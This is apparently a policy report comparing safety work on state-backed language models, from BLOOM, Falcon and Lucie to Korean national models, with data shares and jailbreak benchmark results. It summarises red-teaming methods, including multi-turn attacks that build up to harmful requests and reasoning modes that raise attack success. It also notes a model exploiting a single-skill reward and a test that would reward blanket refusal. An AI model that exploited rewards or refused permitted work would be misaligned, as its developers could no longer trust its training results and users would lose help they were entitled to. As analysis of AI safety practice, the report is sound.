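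BLOOM took shape only after GENCI, the French agency for high-performance computing, gave the BigScience workshop hours on its Jean Zay supercomputer. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries eventually registered and worked in 30 groups. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, supplied storage and some computing, and French research grants paid some of the scientists.

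The final run trained a model with 176 billion parameters on 384 GPUs, taking about three and a half months and 1,082,990 GPU-hours. The team estimates that this run caused about 37 per cent of the project's computing emissions, with the rest coming from trial runs, evaluation and other work. If emissions are a fair guide to machine time, the whole project used between two and three times as much machine time as the final run.

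The state paid for the training run, but the public computing hours did not cover all of the testing. Le Scao and colleagues thank two private donors, the cloud company CoreWeave and the research group EleutherAI, for the computing behind many of the paper's evaluations. Most of those evaluations measured abilities such as translation and summarising, so the shortfall was not specific to safety testing.

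The size of the grant also affected the choice of data. BigScience wanted people to select sources by hand, and its members identified 252. But a model of this size needed more text to use the computing budget, so the team added OSCAR, a collection of web pages that made up 38 per cent of the corpus. It also added OSCAR to follow the usual practice of training on web text. The team considered OSCAR the source with the highest privacy risks and ran a program over it to remove details such as social security numbers.

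BigScience was also short of time. It had planned an international organisation to look after the data on behalf of its rights holders, but could not fully set one up before training began. This is consistent with the pressure to use granted computing hours before they expire.

Even so, BigScience took more care over its data than most developers do. It asked permission from some providers, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept sources separate so it could trace them. It published only 223 of the dataset's 498 parts because licences, privacy and agreements ruled out publishing the rest. Any group of three or more fluent speakers could add a language if they took responsibility for choosing its sources.

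BigScience also had an ethical reason not to filter text by subject. An earlier project's block list for pornography had removed text by or about LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. BigScience therefore checked whether people had written a text for other people to read, and left decisions about content to those who picked the sources. This protects groups whose text crude filters tend to remove, but may leave abusive or dangerous material in the corpus.

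The second main safeguard was the licence. It lets anyone use BLOOM free of charge, subject to 13 restrictions on harmful uses, and also covers models derived from it. A licence may deter a company with lawyers, but it does little against an anonymous fraudster because the model will answer a forbidden request as readily as a permitted one.

BigScience did much less about how the model behaves. After pre-training, it fine-tuned BLOOM to follow instructions, producing BLOOMZ. This took 13 billion tokens, compared with 366 billion in pre-training, and performance stopped improving after 1 to 6 billion. The examples came from 83 datasets and covered 16 kinds of task, such as translation and answering questions. The English collection the team started from excluded harmful content, so BLOOMZ probably saw few dangerous requests and few refusals. Adding more of these examples would have taken people's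 time but little computing.

Two sets of results in the paper concern harm. The first comes from CrowS-Pairs, a test of 1,677 sentence pairs that differ only in the social group they mention, such as a claim that women can't drive and the same claim about men. The team asked BLOOM which sentence was more likely or realistic. A score of 50 means no overall preference for stereotypes, and BLOOM scored 49.8 in English and 50.6 in French. Its score for religion was slightly higher, at about 53 in both languages.

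Le Scao and colleagues take this as a sign of little bias overall, but they warn that the test was designed for a different kind of model and covers few situations. A model that doesn't understand the question and guesses will also score about 50. BLOOM may have been guessing, since its average across differently worded prompts was close to chance on several English reasoning tests in the same paper.

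The other results come from HELM, a benchmark that an outside group ran on many models. BLOOM was among the best for fairness, average for bias and slightly more toxic than average. HELM tested only English, one of BLOOM's 46 languages. Neither CrowS-Pairs nor HELM's toxicity measure tests whether BLOOM would help someone plan a fraud, and the paper reports no red teaming.

So BigScience's ethical effort did go mainly into data and licensing. There are two fair excuses. BLOOM came out in July 2022, about four months before ChatGPT, when few people expected the public to chat with such models. Refusals are also easy to remove from a model with open weights, whereas a licence at least keeps its legal force. But HELM's comparison already included models that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained to follow instructions, so the methods existed. And a workshop with more than 1,200 registered members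 and speakers of dozens of languages was unusually well placed to write refusals. The members' interests explain the gap better than a lack of people does. They had joined to open up a technology that a few companies controlled, and they thought of harm mostly as something done to the people in the data.

BLOOM influenced later French work in the same way. Lucie's developers studied the BLOOM paper, chose training software that BigScience had already used on Jean Zay, and shared BigScience's concern for data rights.

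### Falcon: guardrails for others to add

Abu Dhabi's state-owned Technology Innovation Institute (TII) rented up to 4,096 GPUs from Amazon's cloud instead of depending on a grant of supercomputer time, so an American company supplied the machines for the UAE's national model. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes three models with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. The team began work on the software in August 2022, started training in December and finished training in the first half of 2023.

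According to its paper, Falcon-180B took 43,500 petaflop-days of computing to train. This is hard to compare with BLOOM's figure, which is in GPU hours. At the best speed BigScience reached with the same type of chip, Falcon-180B's training would take about 6.7 million GPU hours, or six times BLOOM's final run. This is an estimate, since TII's hardware may have run faster or slower.

Almazrouei and colleagues say they report mainly on pre-training and leave "further downstream finetuning and alignment to future works". Alignment here means training a model to behave as people want, including refusing dangerous requests. TII released lightly tuned chat versions, but only to demonstrate what was possible.

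The published tests followed the same priorities. The team measured Falcon's accuracy on 18 language tasks and one programming task. Falcon's model card, a summary of the model's uses and limits, includes only one measurement related to harm, the toxicity of the training data. The team found the data about as toxic as other common collections, using a tool that defines toxicity as rude or disrespectful content. A polite explanation of how to poison someone would therefore not count as toxic, and the team acknowledges in the card that the definition misses social bias and harmfulness.

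The Falcon paper's credits, which show roughly how its 14 authors divided their work, list people for web data, hardware, architecture, fine-tuning and evaluation, but nobody for safety or red teaming. BLOOM's credits list many people under "Broader Impacts", which covers its ethical charter, licence and privacy research. Credits don't record hours, but Falcon's would probably have mentioned a red team if there had been one.

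TII's researchers knew which safeguards Falcon lacked, and they strongly recommend that anyone who deploys it add guardrails and test for bias and harm in the intended use. They note that reinforcement learning from human feedback could make the models more robust to adversarial requests. The model card lists researchers and engineers as the intended users and excludes production use without an adequate assessment of risks.

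There is a reasonable argument for this division of labour, since a bank and a children's publisher need different guardrails and TII can't anticipate every use. But both need a model that won't help users poison someone. If TII leaves that basic training to others, each deployer has to do it separately, and most have far less money than an institute that can rent thousands of GPUs. Shared safety training is close to the kind of public good that a state has most reason to provide. The recommendation also won't stop people who want harmful answers, since they will ignore it.

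TII was more cautious with its largest model. It released Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict harmful uses, but released Falcon-180B under a separate licence with rules on responsible use. Like BLOOM's licence, these rules limit what users may do but don't change the model's answers.

Falcon also fits the race models better than most national models do. Almazrouei and colleagues ranked Falcon-180B among the three best language models in the world, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. A developer that close to the leaders has something to gain by doing less safety work. But the paper doesn't show that TII skipped safety training to save time, and a team that cared mostly about pre-training could have made the same choice without a race.

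### What TII promised in Seoul

In May 2024, TII made a public promise about safety by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. It was one of the first 16 organisations to sign, according to the text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI policies. Most of the others were private companies, including OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Naver. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

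The signatories committed to developing and deploying their frontier models responsibly. To show how they would do this, each was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* adds that the frameworks would explain how developers measure their models' risks.

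This gives outsiders a promise with a deadline, which is more than most official statements about national models offer. But the signature doesn't show that TII published a framework in time, and because the commitments are voluntary, a developer that misses the deadline faces embarrassment at most. The government that owns TII could make publication a condition of the institute's next annual budget, a power that the French and Korean governments lack over the private companies they support.

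Even a good framework on severe risks might not cover everyday harms, such as bad medical advice in Arabic. The word "frontier" could narrow the framework further. In their 2023 paper, Almazrouei and colleagues used a definition that covers only models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. If TII applied the same definition to its promise, the promise would cover few of its own models.

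The 2023 paper shows how a well-funded state laboratory set its priorities at the start, when it was closest to the world's leaders. TII has since released several newer series, including Falcon 2 and Falcon 3 in 2024 and Falcon-H1 in 2025. The paper is not evidence of how TII trained those, because TII may have added the alignment work it had left for later.

### Lucie: two days online

Lucie's public support included time on Jean Zay, again given by GENCI. Hunter (2025), one of Lucie's developers, dates the wider OpenLLM France project from September 2024 to August 2026 and names Bpifrance, the public investment bank, as its funder. The French press report *Les concepteurs de Lucie, une IA française destinée à l’éducation* adds that the software company Linagora had won a call for projects under the France 2030 investment plan. This is probably the same money, since Bpifrance manages many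 France 2030 awards.

Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025) report in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* that the team used the machine time to train a model of 6.7 billion parameters on 3.1 trillion tokens. The training took about 500,000 GPU hours on 512 GPUs of a newer type than BLOOM's, and most of it took place between September and December 2024.

Lucie's developers, like BLOOM's, cared a lot about data. They wanted at least as much French as English, and they avoided copyrighted text where they could. After training began, they found copyrighted material in one source and left it out of the published dataset, but the model had already been trained on it.

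Lucie's developers did not have the people for alignment. Gouvert and colleagues write that they never set out to build a general chat assistant, and that collecting the data for reinforcement learning and similar methods was "beyond our resources in terms of time and human labor". This is a developer's own account of the mismatch between the support states give and the support safety work needs. At an assumed €2 per GPU hour, Lucie's main training run used about €1 million of machine time. If the team could have exchanged 5 per cent of that for cash, the €50,000 would have paid for 2,000 hours of work at €25 an hour, enough to write 12,000 examples of good answers to difficult requests at ten minutes each.

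But the new grant, which had begun only a few months before the launch, was meant to pay for aligned versions of Lucie, developed with a larger group of partners. The team could have waited for the results.

Linagora opened a public chatbot on 23 January 2025. The Lucie model released at that time was trained to follow instructions using four general datasets, none of them dedicated to safety. One consisted of real conversations with ChatGPT, so Lucie may have picked up some refusals by imitation.

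The team soon replaced this model with another, Lucie-7B-Instruct-v1.1. The numbers of examples it used for the new version show its priorities:

| Type of example | Number |
|---|---|
| All examples | 1,384,420 |
| Mainly French | 85,187 |
| From two sets of mathematics problems | 199,918 |
| About Lucie and its makers | 480 |
| From dedicated safety sets | 0 |

The team also removed answers that named other companies' models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, so that Lucie would not present itself as one of them. It describes no similar filter for harmful answers. Even if every tuning example had been the maximum length, the total would have been less than 0.2 per cent of the number of tokens used in pre-training.

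Gouvert and colleagues attribute the replacement to better benchmark results. Their chosen data mix scored more than twice as high as the next-best mix on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, French grammar and summaries. One of them, TruthfulQA, checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but none checks whether it refuses dangerous requests. After a public failure, the team still used the same kinds of test to choose between versions.

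Lucie's launch went badly from the start. Le Bonbon's *“Lucie,” the French AI supported by the government, shut down* (2025) reports that Linagora had planned a one-month trial but closed the site by 25 January after mockery on social media. One much-ridiculed exchange was about the square root of a goat. Yadav (2025), in *AI Chatbot Backed by French Government Bids World “Au Revoir”*, also describes inaccurate and nonsensical answers.

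Linagora admitted the launch was premature. In a statement quoted in *Les concepteurs de Lucie, une IA française destinée à l’éducation*, it described Lucie as an academic research project. It had known that instruction tuning was only partly complete, but had wrongly thought it could put the site online anyway.

### Three different failures

Press coverage of Lucie mixed up three problems that call for different remedies.

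| Problem | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | Nonsense answers; weak mathematics | Better training data, a larger model or more tuning |
| Missing safeguards | No dedicated safety data; a press complaint about moderation | Examples of refusals, filters on the website, red teaming |
| A bad release decision | Linagora's own statement | A closed trial, clearer warnings or a later date |

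Lucie made up a square root for a goat because it was a poor-quality model. After its last stage of pre-training, it solved only 23.5 per cent of the GSM8K problems, and its developers considered it closer to Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, than to the newer Llama 3. They could therefore expect frequent mistakes. Safety training would have done little to prevent these, because a model can learn to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for bomb recipes, and still invent answers to nonsensical questions.

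There is less evidence about missing safeguards. In a headline listed in *Article de presse*, from the French free-software association April, franceinfo complained of both factual errors and an "absence de modération" (lack of moderation). This fits the lack of safety data, but a headline doesn't show how often Lucie gave harmful answers or how serious they were. Linagora ran the website itself, so it could have added a filter.

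The release decision did the most damage, because it exposed the public to weaknesses that the team already knew about. Linagora's January statement, in which the company admitted knowing that the tuning was incomplete, is better evidence of what the team knew than the paper's statement that Lucie was never meant to be a chat assistant. The published version of the paper describes the replacement model, so the team revised the text after the original release and may have written that sentence with hindsight.

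The defence that Lucie was academic research is only partly convincing. The same paper mentions a partner for "initial commercial deployments", and the team planned to adapt the model for education. A model for schools needs more safety work than one for researchers, because pupils are more likely to believe wrong answers and less able to judge harmful ones. A few hundred teachers in a closed trial would have found the same absurd answers.

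It is unclear why Linagora didn't wait. The approaching Paris summit may have influenced the timing, but there is no direct evidence that a funder asked for a January launch. The team may just have been eager to show its work. BLOOM's developers released an unaligned model in 2022 and earned respect for it, but by 2025 people who opened a chat window expected something like ChatGPT.

The missing safeguards count as underinvestment in safety, and so does the release decision, since judging whether a model is ready is one of the cheapest kinds of safety work. Poor quality counts only where a wrong answer could hurt someone. The actual harm seems to have been mostly to the reputation of Linagora and its backers, and closing the site ended it quickly. However, this took only the chatbot offline, and anyone could still download the underlying model.

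After the launch failed, the developers planned to adapt Lucie for teaching and to align it by training it on preference data, which records which of several answers people like best. Their grant had provided for alignment work from the start.

### What the three cases can establish

| | BLOOM | Falcon (2023) | Lucie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, GPU hours | 1.1 million | About 6.7 million (estimate) | 0.5 million, on newer GPUs |
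| Tuning | General tasks, in BLOOMZ | Light, as a demonstration | General tasks, as a demonstration |
| Published tests related to harm | Bias, plus an outside group's toxicity test | Toxicity of the training data | Truthfulness only |
| Main precaution | Data governance and licence | Advice to deployers; licence for the largest model | Care over data rights |

All three teams released a model before giving it any substantial safety training, which shows that teams can neglect safety without a contest like Korea's. The Falcon and Lucie teams both described in print the safety work they had left undone, so such neglect doesn't always come from ignorance.

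The cases are less useful for choosing between explanations. A small budget is a good explanation for Lucie but not for Falcon, whose owner could afford thousands of GPUs and presumably some safety staff. Competition with the world's leading developers might explain Falcon, but it is unlikely to explain Lucie, which was years behind them. Support given as computing time is consistent with both French models, but TII, which had no such restriction, did the least about harm in its first paper. Falcon also counts against the theory that public ownership protects quality, though a single laboratory can't refute it, particularly as BLOOM's developers differed from TII in almost every other way too.

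These three cases are also not independent. Julien Launay and Daniel Hesslow were major contributors to BLOOM and then worked on Falcon, and Lucie's team took advice from Rachel Bawden, another major contributor to BLOOM. If researchers in this community learned to value open data and benchmark scores more than refusals, they may have carried that preference from one project to the next, whoever funded it. The cases also differ in date, and a choice that was normal in July 2022 looked careless by January 2025. Lucie is well known because it failed in public. A national model that refused to help with fraud would not have made the news, so famous cases are likely to make state-backed developers look worse than they are.

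Lucie offers a better test than more examples of famous failures would. The later grant gave much the same team money and partners for alignment. If the team's next models refuse more dangerous requests without refusing more harmless ones, the earlier lack of people was probably a large part of the problem. If they improve only on mathematics and French, the cause is more likely what the team and its funder chose to measure.

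## What technical reports of 2025 and 2026 disclose

Korean companies have published technical reports on models they built with state support, and some describe far more safety work than the papers on BLOOM, Falcon and Lucie. SK Telecom reports the number of its safety examples. Companies write these reports partly to advertise their models, so good results need more checking than admissions of weakness. But few other documents show outsiders how a team divided its training between safety and everything else.

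### SK Telecom's safety data

SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter text model that the company built for the national programme. Pre-training took about 70 days on 512 GPUs, or roughly 860,000 GPU hours. SK Telecom then fine-tuned the model in two stages, which the table combines, on a total of 9,049,664 examples.

| Category | Examples | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
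|---|---|---|---|
| General | 3,780,521 | 41.8% | 9.2% |
| Agent tasks | 1,747,000 | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Knowledge and science | 1,597,647 | 17.7% | 20.1% |
| Mathematics | 725,323 | 8.0% | 27.8% |
| Code | 601,785 | 6.6% | 12.2% |
| Instruction following | 514,528 | 5.7% | 2.1% |
| Safety | 82,860 | 0.9% | 0.14% |

Safety is the smallest category by number of examples and by number of tokens. Its share of tokens is lower because a typical safety example is about 1,000 tokens long, while mathematics examples average about 23,000 because they include long chains of reasoning. Still, there are 82,860 safety examples, whereas Lucie's developers used no dedicated safety datasets.

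SK Telecom made these examples largely by machine. It collected English and Korean prompts, including dangerous requests and harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse, and sorted them into 50 combinations of subject and task. Each combination had its own safety specification, a short set of requirements for a good answer. SK Telecom then gave a reasoning model each prompt with the matching specification, and the model wrote the answer. The company filtered out answers that contained dangerous details, used the wrong language or refused unnecessarily. When a request had a harmless purpose, it preferred answers that safely served that purpose over flat refusals.

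Reinforcement learning followed, with about 100,000 prompts in total. Every stage covered instruction following, human preferences and tool use, and later stages added safety. The safety material included red-teaming prompts, and another language model rated the answers on nine dimensions, such as illegal activity, hate and informativeness. A safe and useful answer therefore received a higher reward than a refusal. SK Telecom doesn't say how many of the prompts were about safety.

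SK Telecom trained these skills together because, when it trained one capability alone, the model often learned to exploit that reward and got worse at behaviour the reward didn't cover. This is the same multitask problem that arises in grant contracts, but within a single training run. The company's engineers dealt with it by rewarding several things at once and repeatedly checking for the model's weakest behaviour. A ministry could take a similar approach when funding models.

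### How A.X K2 did against SK Telecom's own attackers

SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* includes safety results in a subsection on Korean-language evaluations. The main results table, which comes earlier, omits safety and covers mathematics, Korean, code, science and knowledge, general ability and agent tasks.

For this test, SK Telecom used 224 adversarial prompts in Korean. Its annotators wrote some of them, and the rest came from an internal red-teaming event. The test is harder than most single-question tests because 78 per cent of the prompts are conversations that build up to the harmful request over several messages. The longest has 78 messages. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether each attack succeeded.

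SK Telecom tested its model, the model's predecessor A.X K1, and two Chinese open models, each with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering). The figures are attack success rates, so a lower figure is safer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 12.1% | 33.9% |
| A.X K1 | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 66.1% | 40.6% |

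The improvement over A.X K1 is large in both modes. Well over half of the attacks on A.X K1 succeeded, and SK Telecom supplied that model for defence use, though the defence version may have had extra filters or training. A.X K1 had already been trained on an earlier version of the same safety data, so the existence of a safety dataset is a poor guide to how a model will behave.

A.X K2 is much less safe with reasoning switched on. Attackers succeeded with 76 of the 224 prompts, compared with 27 without reasoning. In the malicious-use category, they succeeded with 30 of 57 prompts against A.X K2 but only 14 of the same prompts against Qwen3.5. SK Telecom measured most of the abilities it advertises with reasoning on, so a customer who wants the model's best performance in mathematics or science also gets its weaker safeguards.

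The model may have been safer without reasoning because safety examples made up 2.1 per cent of its fine-tuning data in that mode, but only 0.5 per cent of the data with reasoning. Results from one model can't prove this, particularly as the later reinforcement learning used both modes about equally. SK Telecom could test the explanation at little expense by adding safety examples with reasoning and running the 224 prompts again.

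The comparison with Qwen3.5 is less certain than the precise figures make it look. With 224 prompts, chance alone could move A.X K2's figure for reasoning by about six points either way, and some categories have only about 30 prompts. SK Telecom also used red-teaming prompts in both training and the test, and doesn't explain how it kept the two sets apart. If the same people wrote both sets, A.X K2 had been trained on their habits, an advantage that the Chinese models lacked.

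SK Telecom published a test that its model lost, which makes the test more credible. The company acknowledges that reasoning can make the model easier to attack and says it is still working on this. However, the report's list of limitations omits the problem, covering computing constraints and the model's inability to process images. The company says its priorities for its next models are adding image processing and increasing their size.

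### LG's 96.1 per cent

LG AI Research gave safety a more prominent place in its *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (January 2026), which includes a safety score among the eight charts on its first page. The model has 236 billion parameters, and LG thanks the government's programme for lending the GPUs that made development at this scale possible.

LG trained K-EXAONE for safety in a final stage called preference learning, which also covered chat, creative writing, instruction following and tool use. The model produced several answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored best on written criteria. Earlier reinforcement learning covered mathematics, code, science and instruction following. LG doesn't say how many examples in any stage were about safety.

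It says much more about the test. LG's researchers thought that existing lists of AI risks were too Western for a Korean national model, so they wrote their own, with 226 kinds of risk in four groups:

| Group | Kinds of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Universal human values | 55 | Encouraging self-harm |
| Social safety | 75 | Helping someone commit a crime |
| Korean sensitivity | 60 | Distorting the history of a territorial dispute |
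| Future risk | 36 | Getting round an AI system's safeguards |

They then wrote or collected ten test cases for each kind, 2,260 in all, and named the test KGC-Safety. Some cases are direct questions, while others are adversarial, run over several turns or use one of the model's other languages. A small OpenAI model judged the answers. K-EXAONE answered safely in 96.1 per cent of cases, compared with 92.5 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 58.0 per cent for LG's earlier and much smaller EXAONE 4.0.

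LG built EXAONE 4.0 before the national programme began and K-EXAONE with the programme's help, and K-EXAONE was far safer. On its face, this is good evidence against underinvestment, because K-EXAONE should have been less safe if public money had crowded out safety work at LG.

One objection is that LG wrote the test that its own model passed. Even without cheating, LG could have used the list of 226 risks behind the test to choose training examples, so that its model practised the subjects it was later tested on, while OpenAI's engineers had no such list. Sekine of Japan's JAI-Trust project similarly argues that developers shouldn't simply write their own tests.

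The results by group partly support this. K-EXAONE and the American model gpt-oss-120b tied on social safety, at 96.9 per cent. The largest gap was on Korean sensitivity, where K-EXAONE scored 94.3 per cent and gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3. This group accounts for more than half of K-EXAONE's overall lead. That could be a real advantage, because a foreign developer is unlikely to know how North Korean defectors are insulted in Seoul. But LG judges this group partly by Korean law, including the National Security Act, so a high score also reflects political caution, such as avoiding forbidden opinions about North Korea, which does not necessarily make a model better at refusing to help with fraud.

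KGC-Safety also measures only the share of safe answers, so a model that refused every question would presumably score very well. LG publishes no rate of needless refusals.

### Two tests that LG did not grade itself on alone

LG also tested both models on WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful prompts, many of them disguised. Here the order was reversed, with K-EXAONE giving safe answers in 89.9 per cent of cases and gpt-oss-120b in 98.2 per cent. The Korean model therefore gave more than five times as many unsafe answers (10.1 against 1.8 per cent).

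This test weakens LG's claim to lead but strengthens the case that its safety work was real. K-EXAONE scored 27 points higher on WildJailbreak than EXAONE 4.0, which scored 62.8, and LG didn't write the questions. It also did better than comparable Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. K-EXAONE is seven times as large as its predecessor, which may explain part of the gain, but making a model larger doesn't by itself train it to refuse harmful requests.

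The January model does worse on a newer test, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which contains 1,235 adversarial tasks in English and Korean. They cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence, crime and fraud, and leaks of sensitive military or infrastructure information. Each task has a list of yes-or-no questions, six on average, for judging how harmful an answer is. Each also has a harmless version with similar wording, to show whether a model refuses too much.

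The model card for LG AI Research's next model, *K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B*, gives scores on this test. The table combines them with the January results. Higher scores are safer, and a dash means neither document gives a score.

| Model | KGC-Safety (LG's own) | WildJailbreak | ROK-FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 99.8 | – | 89.5 |
| K-EXAONE | 96.1 | 89.9 | 60.9 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 58.0 | 62.8 | – |
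| gpt-oss-120b | 92.5 | 98.2 | – |
| Qwen3.5 | 92.0 | – | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 82.8 | – | 47.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 69.3 | – | 73.2 |

The first K-EXAONE scored 96.1 on LG's test and 60.9 on ROK-FORTRESS. Qwen3.5 scored lower than K-EXAONE on LG's test but 25 points higher on ROK-FORTRESS. The two tests measure different things, and ROK-FORTRESS concentrates on severe harms, so some drop is unsurprising. But requests involving severe harms are the ones a government would most want its national model to refuse. The LG score alone therefore gives a much too favourable picture of the January model.

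K-EXAONE 2.0 came out in August 2026 and is more than three times as large as the first model. *K-EXAONE 2.0 Technical Report* (Choi, Choi et al., 2026) names safety based on Korean society and culture as one of the aims of training, and counts safety among the model's clearest strengths. The model's gain of almost 29 points on ROK-FORTRESS supports that claim. However, the test appeared in May, too late for LG to have prepared the first model for it but early enough that it could have influenced the second. The first model's January score is therefore a better measure of how LG's safety training handled unfamiliar questions.

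LG's own test is now too easy to be useful, because a score of 99.8 means about five failures in 2,260 cases, which leaves almost nothing to learn from or improve. Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Institute Releases Korea's Largest 75 Billion Parameter 'K-EXAONE 2.0'* reports an average of 94.6 over the two tests as proof of the model's technical safety, but the average obscures the lower score on the harder test. The newspaper also reports that the food and drug safety ministry uses a related LG model in a system for reviewing drugs, where the harder test's score matters more.

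LG's licence became looser as its safety scores rose. The January licence forbade uses that spread false or harmful information or cause physical or financial harm. LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such restrictions, although LG still tells users in the model card not to misuse the model. TII had tightened the licence for its largest Falcon. Better training probably does more for safety than the clauses LG dropped.

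The theory that domestic competition crowds out safety work fits poorly with the reports from SK Telecom and LG. Both companies substantially improved their safety results while competing for places in the programme. The ministry raised the value of the test that includes safety from 10 points to 15 between rounds, which may have prompted the improvement. The earlier models may also have been so weak that a little work produced large gains. Neither report shows what the companies would have done without the competition, and they might have done more safety work. But their work does not show the kind of neglect seen in Lucie.

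### Safety as one teacher among many

Upstage and Motif Technologies used a different method. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Upstage trained twelve specialist models and then taught a single model to imitate them. For each prompt, the single model writes its own answer, one specialist scores every word choice, and training moves the model towards what the specialist would have written. Three specialists cover reasoning, five cover agents and tools, and the other four cover instruction following, human preferences, safety, and abstention (declining to answer when the model doesn't know).

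This shows that Upstage treated safety as a task in its own right, but not how much work went into it, since the twelve specialists may not have taken equal effort. Upstage says it leaves the make-up of its data for the first two stages of post-training out of the report, so outsiders can't calculate a figure like SK Telecom's 0.9 per cent. It describes its agent training at length, including how it checks that a spreadsheet task has a correct answer. Its headline results cover knowledge and reasoning, agent tasks and Korean.

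Upstage sends each prompt to exactly one specialist, which may be a weak point because some dangerous requests belong to two subjects. A request for a program that steals passwords could go to the coding specialist or the safety specialist, and the final model would learn different things from each. Upstage may well have handled such cases, for example by training the coding specialist to refuse, but red teamers should still test them first.

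Motif's *Motif 3* (2026) also describes teacher models, but a single one covers dialogue quality, instruction following and safety. A shared teacher could learn to balance helpfulness against caution better than two separate ones. It could also become weaker on safety if most of its training is about pleasant conversation. Motif's team was small, so it may have chosen this arrangement as much for lack of staff as on principle.

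These choices fit the contest's incentives, but that doesn't prove the incentives caused them. Upstage says in its introduction that the field is moving towards agents that carry out long tasks, a trend every ambitious private developer was also following in 2026. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) introduced Upstage's previous model through three challenges that a company without public money could also have listed: scarce data, the order and quality of training material, and reinforcement learning for reasoning.

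### Why a small share of data can hide a lot of work

SK Telecom's two figures, 0.9 per cent and 0.14 per cent, measure the same data, yet one is more than six times the other. That gap is one reason to be cautious about treating either as proof of neglect.

The share also depends on how much other data a team uses. If SK Telecom had added another million mathematics examples, safety's share would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.82 per cent with no change in the company's safety work. A modern model needs huge numbers of examples to become good at long agent tasks, whereas refusing to explain how to make a bomb is simpler to learn.

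Researchers sometimes limit safety data on purpose. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) starts with only 1,000 harmful prompts and stops fine-tuning early. The aim is to teach the model some useful habits, such as thinking about safety guidelines, while keeping its answers varied enough for reinforcement learning to improve them. Longer fine-tuning would have increased the amount of safety training but made the reinforcement learning less effective.

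The 0.9 per cent excludes the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which SK Telecom's model generated 16 answers to each prompt. The company doesn't disclose what share of those prompts were about safety. If it was one in ten, a figure assumed here only for illustration, the model would have trained on 160,000 safety answers, about twice the number in the fine-tuning data. The true number could be much higher or lower.

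Human effort per example varies even more. The safety group of Japan's LLM-jp writes its examples by hand and increased their number from 244 to 1,800. At ten minutes each, the rate assumed earlier for Lucie, the full set would take 300 hours. Those 1,800 examples would make up only 0.02 per cent of the examples in SK Telecom's mixture, but because people wrote them, the Japanese group may have put more thought into each one than SK Telecom could put into each of its 82,860. A large share of safety examples would also be weak evidence of a large effort, because a developer with a good teacher model can produce another 100,000 refusals in a few days, many of them nearly identical.

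Some safety work is reported under other headings. SK Telecom tested A.X K2 on 836 questions about Korean manufacturing, including 166 with no valid answer, to check whether the model would indicate this. A.X K2 scored 69.0 out of 100 overall, the best of six models, but only 41.4 when a reference document contained a false claim. SK Telecom calls closing this gap a priority. The company classifies the test as readiness for industry, but it is also safety work, because such a mistake could hurt an engineer in a chemical plant who relies on an outdated manual. Upstage trains its model on simulated customers who fail an identity check, which could prevent fraud, but classifies this as agent training.

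Reviews done before a project starts don't appear in tables of training examples either. LG AI Research's *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust* reports that the company reviewed about 60 projects in 2025 and identified 219 potential risks. These figures show that people spent time on safety, but they cover all of LG's AI research and don't show how serious the risks were or how well LG dealt with them.

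So the share is useful mainly for comparing similar things. SK Telecom could compare A.X K2 with its next model. It could also compare examples that include reasoning with those that don't, where the low figure may explain a measured weakness. A reader learns very little from comparing companies that define "safety" differently.

### What more openness would add

The publicly funded developers of Switzerland's Apertus released the training code and data-preparation scripts along with the model, so outsiders can check what went into it in more detail than any table of examples would allow. They filtered toxic text and personal information out of the corpus and trained the model to make it less likely to repeat its sources word for word. SK Telecom, by comparison, masked e-mail addresses and phone numbers in the text it collected itself but used public datasets as it found them, relying on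 their publishers to have dealt with personal data.

The universities behind Apertus can publish their training recipe at much less competitive risk than a Korean company in a contest, because they have no rival waiting to copy it. Published scripts show what developers removed from the data, but not how many hours they spent looking for faults. Openness also does not make a model refuse harmful requests.

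India's budget doesn't show how much of the money for models goes to safety work, so even a table like SK Telecom's would help. The IT ministry could estimate the amount much better if Sarvam and BharatGen both published the number of safety examples, the number of safety prompts in reinforcement learning and the hours of red teaming for each new model. Collecting these figures would take almost no extra work, because the engineers already need the first two to run the training.

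The most important omission from the Korean reports is independent safety testing. The Korea AI Safety Institute helped assess the contest's models, but neither SK Telecom nor LG includes a safety result from an independent body in its report. SK Telecom does take measurements for five capability tests from an outside evaluator, Artificial Analysis. It could do the same for safety if the ministry released the safety scores it already has for each team.

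The table compares the reports of the two companies that have come first in a round of the contest, LG in January and SK Telecom in August. Neither company gives a figure for safety staff or spending. SK Telecom lists 43 contributors under model engineering, data engineering, computing infrastructure, and business and compliance. Some of them must have done the safety work, but the list doesn't show who or for how long.

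| Item | A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | K-EXAONE (LG, January) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples in fine-tuning | 82,860, or 0.9% | Not disclosed |
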